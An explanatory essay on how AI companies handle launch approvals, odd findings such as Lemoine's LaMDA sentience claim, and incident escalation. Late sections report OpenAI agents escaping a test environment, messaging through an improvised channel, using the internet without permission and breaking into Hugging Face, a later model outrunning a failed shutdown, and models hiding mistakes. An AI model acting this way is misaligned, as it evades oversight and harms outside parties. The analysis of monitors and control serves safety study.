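Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism from Kokotajlo and other former employees by saying it was proud of its safety record.

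OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by chance, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman. An employee brought it up with one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

In this case, Microsoft launched the model without the required sign-off. It had both the model and the users, so nothing prevented its engineers from releasing one to the other. A company can enforce such a rule more reliably by programming its release system to wait for a recorded approval. Microsoft's first denial also suggests that, more than a year later, its spokespeople could not easily find out which model the company had tested on the public.

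Approval after a test is much less useful than approval before it. The board's members already knew that the test in India had gone ahead, so refusing approval would have meant accusing colleagues at a partner company. Google's framework allows small external releases before a full assessment, but only if the governance function accepts the risk first. The test in India could have gone ahead under a similar exception if someone had asked for one beforehand.

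### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has reduced the number of launches that need a person's approval. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in product updates. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from AI, with a list of requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

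Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Former employees told NPR that product managers were not experts in privacy and that self-assessment could become box-ticking. In October 2025, according to Business Insider, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

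There are good reasons to automate some of this. A person who approves dozens of trivial changes a day will stop reading them carefully, while software applies the same rule every time. Automation also gives experts more time to review chatbots instead of button colours. But the software may approve risky updates by mistake. Meta has not published the real figures, but suppose it made 10,000 such decisions a year and automated 9,000 of them. If 1% of the automated decisions wrongly approved a risky update, 90 risky updates would launch with no human review. Audits would find some of these, but usually after people had started using the product.

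The change also shifts the burden of proof. Engineers used to have to satisfy an assessor before releasing an update, but now an employee who thinks the software missed something has to persuade the company to overrule a recorded decision that the update is safe.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what Meta's chatbots could say, and staff and contractors used it when building and training them. One passage allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Another allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

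Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Meta had not changed some other passages Reuters had raised, including the one about race.

Senior people from the right departments reviewed and approved text that Meta could not defend in public for a day. It is still unclear why. One plausible explanation is that several departments shared the job of approving a very long document, so each could assume that another had read the difficult pages. Alternatively, they may have read the passage and thought it acceptable, perhaps because a stricter rule would have made the chatbots less engaging.

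The mistake could also have kept testers from reporting later ones. Testers judge a chatbot's answers against the company's standards, so a tester who saw the chatbot flirt with a 13-year-old could have looked up the rule and recorded a pass. No finding would then have reached the launch review, however strict its sign-off rule.

### Labels, leaks and the refusals nobody sees

A review process existed on paper in all four cases, but in three of them someone had put the product or decision in a category that needed less scrutiny. Bard was called an experiment, the Indian trial was called a small test, and the updates that Meta automated were called low-risk. These descriptions may have been accurate, but the people who chose them often had a launch to protect, and a reviewer who accepts the category gives up much of the case for closer scrutiny. Companies should have someone outside the product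 team choose the category, or at least let a reviewer challenge it. The fourth case, Meta's chatbot standards, is different because the reviewers themselves approved the wrong thing.

The public learned about all four from journalists, who relied on leaked documents or on current and former employees. The companies responded with denials, corrections or explanations. Microsoft changed its position on the model used in its test, and Meta changed its position on romantic conversations with children. Without the leaks, outsiders would probably still believe that all these reviews had worked.

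Leaks give a one-sided picture, though. An employee whose warning succeeded has little reason to call a reporter. The company usually doesn't want to announce that it nearly released something dangerous, or to tell its rivals what it was building. If a review board stopped 20 bad launches in a year and let two through, the public might hear only about the two.

Most publicly known refusals are ones that companies chose to reveal. Google has said that it held back facial recognition and its Imagen image generator. Microsoft's Brad Smith said in 2019 that the company had declined to sell facial recognition to a California police force for use in officers' cars and body cameras. Meta announced its speech generator Voicebox in 2023 but withheld the model because people could misuse it. These examples show that large companies sometimes give up a product or a sale, but they are much weaker evidence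 of what happens when a reviewer wants to stop a flagship product that a rival has already launched.

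## What happens to a finding nobody was looking for

Launch reviewers can weigh only the findings that someone has recognised as relevant to safety, and testers sometimes come across things the company has no name for. Suppose a tester is checking the health chatbot's doses while posing as a widower who writes to it every evening. The chatbot remembers their earlier conversations, and when the widower mentions that he might see a doctor instead, it replies that it would miss their talks. The answer counts as a pass because the dose was right.

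### Why such findings are hard to escalate

The tester finds the reply worrying, but the reporting form has boxes only for wrong doses, self-harm and privacy, and none for a chatbot that makes a lonely widower reluctant to see a doctor. The form has no severity scale for this either, so nobody can say whether the reply is more or less serious than a wrong dose. Engineers could not tell whether a fix had worked, because nobody has decided how much attachment is too much. No team is responsible for the problem, since the medical reviewers handle accuracy and the privacy team handles stored conversations.

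The first person to hear about the finding, probably the test lead, has to judge whether it is true and whether the company wants to prevent that kind of thing. Repeating the conversation a few dozen times would show whether the chatbot does this regularly. But the test lead may have no authority to decide whether the company should care, because that is a question of policy. A test lead who thinks that users' feelings are none of the company's business will see little point in repeating the conversation, so nobody may find out how common the problem is.

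Figures from Microsoft suggest that reports of AI problems are rejected more often because they are out of scope than because the problem can't be confirmed. The company sorts AI problems using its "Bug Bar", a list of categories and severity levels. Its security response centre handled more than 600 full AI safety or security cases in 2025. It classed 28% of them as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% as "not a safety harm", and it could not reproduce the problem in 4.5%. Many of the rejections were surely correct. But Microsoft added categories to the Bug Bar over the past year, so some reports that fit the list now would presumably not have fit before.

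An unexpected finding can still get a response if it resembles a familiar problem. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to reach files without leaving a trace in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. This was plainly a security problem, and Microsoft already had a team for such problems and records it could use to check how far any damage might have spread.

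### Blake Lemoine's assignment

A finding with none of these advantages reached Google's executives in 2022. It was about LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system for generating chatbots, which Google had not yet released to the public.

In 2021 a safety team was assessing whether LaMDA was fit for public products. The team had a long list of concerns, including bias, but could not find enough people to test for bias. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, later told Futurism that the vice president in charge of safety asked Lemoine's manager for help, and that testing LaMDA for bias became part of his job for one quarter. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes the group's work more broadly, as testing for hate speech and other toxic behaviour.

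When Lemoine tested LaMDA for bias, he had a known category of problem to look for, a way to test for it and developers to report it to. In Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), he described asking LaMDA to finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changing the man's age or race to see whether the ending changed. He also asked it to play a religious officiant in different countries and name its religion. For Israel, where any single answer would show some bias, LaMDA answered with the Jedi Order. When Lemoine found a problem, he passed it to the developers, who could alter the training data or the training method.

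Blake Lemoine became famous for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, a claim that began outside his assignment. He had continued to talk to LaMDA about religion for his "own personal edification", according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), which carries an NPR report. One day LaMDA's answer was that it had a soul.

### From the document to the dismissal

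In late March 2022, Lemoine and an unnamed colleague held nine conversations with LaMDA and edited them into one interview. Lemoine shared it with colleagues in a confidential document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). Sentient means able to have feelings and experiences. LaMDA's answers include claims that it is a person, that it feels joy and sadness, and that being turned off would be exactly like death.

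The two authors disclosed that they had shortened the conversations, moved some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but had kept LaMDA's answers word for word, apart from joining a few together. They also linked to the full transcripts and gave the hours at which the conversations would appear in Google's logs. Colleagues with access could easily check that LaMDA had produced these words, but they couldn't tell from the logs whether there was any feeling behind them.

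The document asked for research but also argued that LaMDA was a person. In the introduction, the authors wrote that they could not answer the question definitively and asked Google to take it seriously. In the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA that the purpose was to convince more engineers that it was a person. An executive who found the argument for personhood absurd could reject the request for research too.

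According to The Washington Post, Lemoine shared the document with executives in April. Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), citing the Post, says that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, rejected the claim. In a statement to Android Central for *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*, Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns under its AI Principles and told him that the evidence did not support his claims.

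Google put Lemoine on paid leave in early June. Fortune (2022) reported the following week that it did so because he had leaked confidential information and taken other provocative steps. He had tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA and had talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as unethical conduct by Google. SFist's *Google engineer claims AI chatbot has a soul, gets put on leave* (2022) cites a New York Times report that he had also given documents to a US senator's office as evidence of religious discrimination.

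The Post published its story on Saturday 11 June, and Lemoine put the interview online. BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* places his leave several days earlier, though some reports treated the publication as its cause. Lemoine had already written a post comparing himself to Margaret Mitchell and predicting that Google would fire him for doing AI ethics work. He later told Mind Matters News that creating intelligent entities was "no longer a private decision".

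Google dismissed him on 22 July, giving breach of confidentiality as its reason. It said he had persistently broken "clear employment and data security policies" and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Most employers would probably have dismissed someone for the same conduct, whatever he believed about the chatbot, though the law sometimes protects staff who take concerns outside the company. But colleagues with strange findings could easily have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

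### Whether the claim was well supported

Almost every prominent researcher who commented thought LaMDA was not sentient, according to Fortune. The main reason was that its training explained its answers. LaMDA had learned to produce plausible replies from a vast amount of human writing, and people often write about souls, loneliness and the fear of death. A system trained this way could produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

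Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told NPR that believing in LaMDA's mind was like seeing a face in the moon. Mitchell did not side with Lemoine, who had compared himself to her. She said that such systems imitate how people speak and never develop intentions. ZDNet's *Sentient?* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thought Lemoine was projecting his own view of the world onto a machine that generates words mindlessly. People had made this mistake before with far simpler software. Marcus noted, in comments that Fortune reported, that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychoanalyst, had convinced some users that it was a person.

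Lemoine's questions made the problem worse. Near the start of the interview, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. According to The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, Google explained that LaMDA tends to follow leading questions.

He had already used a better method in his bias tests. He could have told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted people to know it was *not* sentient, and compared the answers. If it had agreed just as readily, the interview would have been close to worthless as evidence. The host of the Mind Matters podcast had tried something similar with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, by asking it twice whether it was sentient. It answered yes and then no.

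Lemoine replied that GPT-3 only continued a text, whereas LaMDA combined a language model with many other parts and tried to work out the purpose of the conversation. He also relied on an argument he attributed to Alan Turing, that if people cannot reliably tell a program from a human being, they must either accept that the program is conscious or admit that they cannot know whether anyone else is. But people have other grounds for thinking their neighbours are conscious: their neighbours have similar brains and did not learn to speak by imitating billions of written sentences.

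LaMDA's output was also unreliable about simpler facts. It listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, and Lemoine remarked in the interview that it often described doing things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked why, the reply was that it was trying to empathise, an explanation he had no more reason to trust than the original stories.

The interview was therefore very weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient, but it did nothing to show that it was not. Google said there was "lots of evidence against it", as Deseret News reported from the Post, but did not set out that evidence in its public statements. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) quotes a post in which Lemoine wrote that there was no scientific evidence on the question because there was no accepted scientific definition of sentience. He was right about the lack of a definition, but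 that gave him as much reason as Google to be less confident.

Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. That was a fair reply to Lemoine, although a colleague had helped write his document. Dismissing unexpected findings because nobody else has reported them would be a bad general rule, since hundreds of people could use the health chatbot without giving a child's weight in pounds and never see the dose error.

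Timnit Gebru complained that the affair distracted people from the harm AI systems could already do. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reported that Lemoine was still describing LaMDA as racist and biased after his dismissal. That was the finding Google had asked him for, but the public took far less interest in it.

### Whether Google could have handled a stronger claim

Lemoine's claim quickly reached a Google vice president and the head of Responsible Innovation, who considered it. Specialists also reviewed it, and Lemoine got an answer. Many better-supported findings never get that far. But because his claim was weak, its rejection is little evidence of how the reviewers would have treated a strong one.

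Suppose researchers had found instead that abusive messages put a model into a distinctive internal state, that the model gave up points in a game to avoid them, and that both effects remained after developers trained it never to mention feelings. These results would deserve serious study, though they would not prove that the model suffered. In 2022 they would probably have gone to the same reviewers under the same AI Principles, and none of the seven aims in those principles concerned the welfare of an AI system. The reviewers could have checked the experiments, but they had no standard for how strong the evidence must be before Google should act on it.

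The usual remedy, keeping a model from the public after a launch review, would not have suited the problem either, because a model that can suffer could do so earlier, during training and testing. Someone would need the authority to change or stop that work for the model's sake, and it is unclear who at Google had it.

When Google dismissed Lemoine, it said LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. That number doesn't establish that any of the reviews examined whether LaMDA was sentient, since even careful reviews of bias, privacy and dangerous advice could have left that question out.

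Lemoine complained about how he was treated as well as about the conclusion. He told NPR that one of the vice presidents had laughed at him and said that souls "aren't the kind of things we take seriously at Google". If so, the vice president was unwise, because an employee who is laughed at for a weak claim may not report a stronger one later, and others who hear the story may also keep quiet.

Lemoine's complaint about consent is less persuasive. He wanted researchers to ask LaMDA's permission before experimenting on it, and alleged that Google violated his religious beliefs by refusing. To ask, Google would have had to accept much of his conclusion before investigating it. Any permission LaMDA gave would also have been no more reliable than its stories about the classroom.

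Lemoine made the question harder to review by treating it as a religious one. He said in 2023 that he could do nothing to convince people who thought no AI could be sentient, and asked, "So why try?" No company can design a procedure to review a claim that evidence cannot affect, but Google could have designed one for the more modest request in his document. It could have given the question to a few researchers outside the LaMDA team for a fixed period and told Lemoine in writing which results would have changed their minds. Google has said very little publicly about how its review worked, so it may have done some of this.

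### Teams for risks that have no policy

Lemoine says he also raised a concern that went beyond bias. Developers had trained LaMDA to help users with their needs, and according to him, it had come to treat mental health as the most important need and concluded that it should psychoanalyse people. He thought this was dangerous because many people would turn to chatbots in distress and the systems could not handle it well. He also says Google scrapped a product planned for autumn 2022 partly because of safety concerns he had raised. Both accounts rest on his word. But the psychoanalysis finding seems much less odd now than it would have in 2021, because large companies have since begun regularly testing how chatbots affect users' minds.

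They have also set up teams for technology that existing rules do not cover. The Novel AI Testing team at Google, for example, tests advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. A fixed list of questions and correct answers is of limited use for testing such a feature. A cocktail bar may be a good suggestion for a Friday night out for most people, but a terrible one for somebody whose emails mention a recovery programme. The team therefore built large-scale tests that take the user's context into account.

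Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme advises product teams earlier, while they are still building. The advisers work from Microsoft's general AI principles, and their advice can later become a rule. The Responsible AI Standard now keeps requirements for particular situations separate from the core ones, so Microsoft can add a requirement when a new risk appears without rewriting the rest.

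Guidance on chatbot memory seems to have become rules in this way. Microsoft issued guidance on persistent memory in 2024 and 2025, used a workshop with outside participants to refine its policies, and now has detailed requirements for chatbots that remember their users. Microsoft does not say how much of this resulted from the programme.

Google's team starts its search for risks from a new system, and Microsoft's programme starts from a new capability. Both approaches are sensible, but Lemoine's claim started from a strange result he got in conversations outside his assignment. Google's testers would surely have examined a system as new as LaMDA, though perhaps only for familiar harms. Neither company explains in its published account where an employee should send a result that fits no category, or who has to reply. The tester who posed as a widower might still find the right adviser by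 asking around, as Google's safety team found Lemoine.

### Human-like behaviour as a design risk

Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers cases like the widower's. It applies to AI products that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them over time. Product teams must use techniques to prevent behaviour that makes a system seem human. They must also set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft's measures for consumer products include standing instructions to the model, filters, responses designed for users who mention suicide, age limits and parental controls.

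If the health chatbot were a Microsoft product, the tester could now report its remark about missing their talks as a breach of the policy. The product team would be responsible for fixing it. Engineers could count how often the chatbot claimed to have feelings, change its instructions and count again.

Under Microsoft's policy, LaMDA's remarks about loneliness and death would also count as faults, because they could mislead or entangle a user. Lemoine took them as information about LaMDA, but the policy doesn't require anyone to decide whether they are true. This is a good approach for a product team, since a widower who puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot says it would miss him is harmed whether or not it really would.

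Lemoine has reached a similar practical conclusion, though he thinks that some AI systems have feelings and can suffer. He told Futurism that he was leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for about 30 years because people were not ready for it.

The hard part is deciding when a chatbot sounds too human. "I'm sorry you're in pain" sounds human, but a health chatbot that avoided every such phrase might put off frightened people who needed its advice. Microsoft does not explain in its report where it sets the limit.

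The policy could also make it harder to study whether a model has feelings. Once developers have trained a model never to claim them, its silence is as uninformative as LaMDA's claims were. A tester who sees such a claim will report it as a fault and engineers will remove it, possibly without anyone asking what produced it. Little is lost if the claim only repeated patterns in the training data. Companies could cheaply keep the model's earlier answers, along with the version that gave them, for researchers who want to investigate by other means.

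### Evidence about a model's own welfare

Microsoft describes harms to people from emotional conversations. Google does not mention AI welfare among the subjects of its AGI Futures Council. Neither company names, in its published account of AI governance, a person or team who would receive evidence that a model might be suffering, though either may have an arrangement it has not described.

Anthropic has been more public about the question. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare, to study whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration and what to do if they do. The next month it published a preliminary welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 alongside its safety test results. The assessors looked at what the model did when given a choice, as well as what it said about itself. The model consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed apparent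 distress when users kept asking for harmful material.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave the model the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse. The company said it remained highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status. So evidence about a model's welfare reached people who could change the product, and they acted on it without settling whether the model was sentient.

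They could act on weak evidence because few users would ever encounter the change, and those who did could start a new conversation at once. The assessors had also set out to look for such evidence, so they already had tests for it and colleagues who expected a result. An Anthropic engineer who came across something similar by accident would at least know which team to tell. It is less clear who would decide what to do if the evidence were strong and the remedy expensive, such as abandoning a training run. Anthropic did not say who would when it announced the programme or the new feature.

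## How urgent alerts travel and where they stop

Researchers may have only minutes to respond to an alert about a live product or a running test, whereas they can take months to study a strange finding such as Lemoine's. The first person to see the alert usually has to act before anyone knows the cause.

### The steps of incident response

Suppose a parent reports the health chatbot's tenfold dose to customer support on a Saturday night, when the product is already public. The support worker has to detect the problem by recognizing that this is more than a complaint about quality. The worker then passes the report to whoever is on call, who does the first triage by deciding whether it counts as an incident and how serious it is. To check, that person might ask the chatbot the same question 20 times and get the wrong dose twice.

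The response then needs one person to run it until it is over. Otherwise, the engineers and the medical reviewers may each assume that the other group is dealing with the problem. The person in charge doesn't have to know much about paracetamol but must be able to wake colleagues at night.

Engineers may need days to find the fault, but they can switch off all dosing answers in minutes and should do so before they know the cause. The person on call therefore needs the authority to switch them off alone. If they have to reach the product head first, parents will keep getting dosing answers until the product head picks up the phone.

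Executives still need to hear quickly, because they make decisions that an on-call engineer can't, such as whether to warn every parent who has asked about doses. Lawyers check whether the company must report the incident to a regulator. Afterwards, reviewers should find out why the tests missed the error and add it to the test plan.

Large companies have written procedures like these. In 2025, Microsoft formalised playbooks for AI incidents on 13 topics. A playbook sets out in advance what each department does, so staff don't have to negotiate it during an incident. It is less useful when an incident fits none of the 13 topics, or fits two.

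In May, OpenAI (2026) outlined its own plan in a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's. Alerts can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain it, look for the root cause and work out whether OpenAI has to tell the authorities. The only optional step is a retrospective, which they may hold "if needed".

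OpenAI's description of these steps includes no deadlines and does not identify who can stop a model. It also mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Separate plans are reasonable because a stolen password and a chatbot that encourages self-harm call for different experts, but within two months OpenAI had an incident that belonged under both.

### Microsoft's 11,000 submissions

Microsoft's security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and had about 600 full AI cases that year. It is unclear from Microsoft's summary of the year whether the 11,000 include ordinary software flaws. If they do, the ratio of about one in 18 would be a misleading measure of how many reports get serious attention.

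Microsoft classed about 170 full cases (28%) as "not a vulnerability". Its staff examined these reports and decided that they did not meet the company's definition, but the people who sent them may still have been right about what they saw. Microsoft separately counts the cases in which it failed to reproduce the problem, and there were only about 27 of these.

The parent's report about the tenfold dose could easily end up among the 170. A vulnerability is normally a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and no attacker is involved when a chatbot misplaces a decimal point. An analyst would be correct to close the report as "not a vulnerability", but the child would be no safer unless the analyst also sent it to someone who could fix the dose. Microsoft's centre handles safety cases too, so it may well pass such reports on, but the percentage doesn't show whether it does.

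The percentage also doesn't measure how often the analysts are wrong. If they wrongly closed one in 50 of these cases, they missed three or four real problems, but at one in five they missed 34. Microsoft could find out by having a second team re-examine a random sample of closed cases. The sample should include reports that never became full cases, because staff had less time for those and probably made more mistakes.

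### Why staff dismiss real alerts

Automated monitors make the sorting much harder. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 events, such as actions by AI agents, and 10 of them are serious. It catches nine of the 10, but it also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless events, or about 500. The staff on call receive about 509 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them concern serious events.

Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 98% of the time. Even a conscientious person who investigates 50 of these alerts has about a 40% chance of finding nothing, and will probably look at the next one less carefully. Investigating all 509 at 20 minutes each would take one person about a month of full-time work.

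The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more of the serious events. A second check usually works better. Suppose a slower and more expensive monitor re-examines the 509 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Staff would then see about 33 alerts, eight of them real. They could take each one seriously, but the company would miss one more real incident.

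As with a delayed launch, a weak warning can justify a stop if stopping does little harm. At these odds, stopping for every alert is worthwhile only if a missed incident does more than about 57 times as much harm as a stop. The dosing error is well above that threshold. But stopping a large research run wastes expensive computing time, so the researchers in charge of it will want more proof.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

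In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their closed test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. Together they show how many chances OpenAI's staff had to stop the tests.

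| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an improvised channel, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
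| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI did not yet connect it with the tests |
| 19 July | A security monitor flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

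A team at OpenAI had therefore seen both kinds of misbehaviour about six weeks before the breach. It is unclear whether the team kept this to itself or told someone who did not see why it mattered. Either way, the information was somewhere in the company on 5 July, when the people running the response needed it.

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of the warnings, and false alarms do not explain it. The responders investigated and correctly found that the activity came from a test. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so this finding probably made the activity seem harmless. The responders also needed to check whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets.

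In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they "determined" this. The difference matters because, if the staff were only advising, someone else had the authority to decide and may never have considered the question.

The decision looks worse now than it would have in June, because a timeline drawn up after a disaster includes only the warnings related to it. The same people may have let dozens of similar tests continue that month and been right every time. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the decision by publishing how many such alerts its staff received.

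On 5 July the responders handled the break-in as security staff normally would, by blocking the way in and cancelling the stolen credentials. This fixed the weakness but did not address the agents' habit of looking for weaknesses. By 8 July agents had internet access again. A safety researcher who knew what the team had seen in May might have asked why the agents kept doing this and wanted an answer before the tests resumed.

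OpenAI similarly wrote in the technical report that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding to it can require several specialist teams.

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", which is much closer to admitting a mistake. OpenAI also listed weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings as one of the causes of the incident.

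These admissions make the accounts more believable, but OpenAI is still the main source on what its own staff knew. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation into why the models behaved as they did, but outsiders have less evidence about why OpenAI's staff acted as they did.

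### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced the first changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

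This shifts the burden of proof, as a sign-off rule does for a launch. On 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they would have needed to show that nothing was wrong to continue it. They could not have shown this because there was a problem, so the test would have paused if the alert had ranked among the most serious.

Such a rule would be unworkable if the teams received 509 alerts and only nine were real. OpenAI therefore runs detectors that need little computing power on everything a model produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems to investigate before it alerts anyone. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

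According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since nobody had been running such monitors on those tests. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The monitors may miss a future incident if the agents do something different.

The technical report's plans for a central incident response deal more directly with what went wrong in May and June. OpenAI said it would specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart may be the most useful of these, because in July the tests resumed two days after a serious compromise.

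In September OpenAI added a procedure for making incidents public. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

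The six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day included models that hid their mistakes and models that uploaded files to the public internet. The earliest dated from the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI told the public. The new deadlines should shorten that delay, but they apply to publication and would not have stopped a test.

Four days later, on 20 September, another research model got out of a restricted environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that this time monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

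The broken shutdown does not fully explain those two and a half hours. Under the August rule, people should have paused the run within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Perhaps the alert did not have that priority, or nobody responded, or people tried to stop the model and could not. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient, and OpenAI paused training again. The second pause lasted until 1 October and also covered the evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

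During the pause, OpenAI published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. If companies adopted the idea, a research lead would have to justify continuing a run as well as releasing its result.

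OpenAI responded to the failed shutdown with *Control Room*, a central system it described in November. The system tracks the models running across the company's research systems and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop. This is a sensible default, because a fault then wastes computing time instead of leaving a model running unwatched.

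The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so even a very slow switch would have been fast enough. The 30-minute rule would have helped in June, and the new switch would have helped in September.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

An alert about a dangerous user raises a different problem, because the company may need outside help to contain the danger. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided not to alert them, and OpenAI banned the account.

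On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The attack injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

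OpenAI confirmed the ban and said it had considered going to the police. It explained its decision in an Associated Press story on AM 920 The Answer, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company said it referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning. The details of the internal debate come from the Journal's reporting.

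This alert got much further than the sighting of late May 2026. The monitor caught the messages, employees read them, and managers decided they did not meet the threshold. The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. The managers may have applied the rule correctly, in which case better escalation would have made no difference and OpenAI needed a different rule.

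Companies have good reasons to set a high threshold for reporting accounts to the police. People write about shootings in novels and games, or when they are angry, and almost none of them will hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 flagged accounts belonged to a future attacker, a company that reported them all would send the police after 999 other people for each attacker. Some would be teenagers in distress, for whom an armed officer at the door could be dangerous.

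But banning the account did little for public safety. It stopped the user from misusing that account, but it also meant OpenAI could no longer see what the user wrote there. The danger to other people remained, and nobody outside the company knew about it. Switching off the health chatbot's dosing answers removes the danger, but here the company could only pass the warning to someone who could investigate the person.

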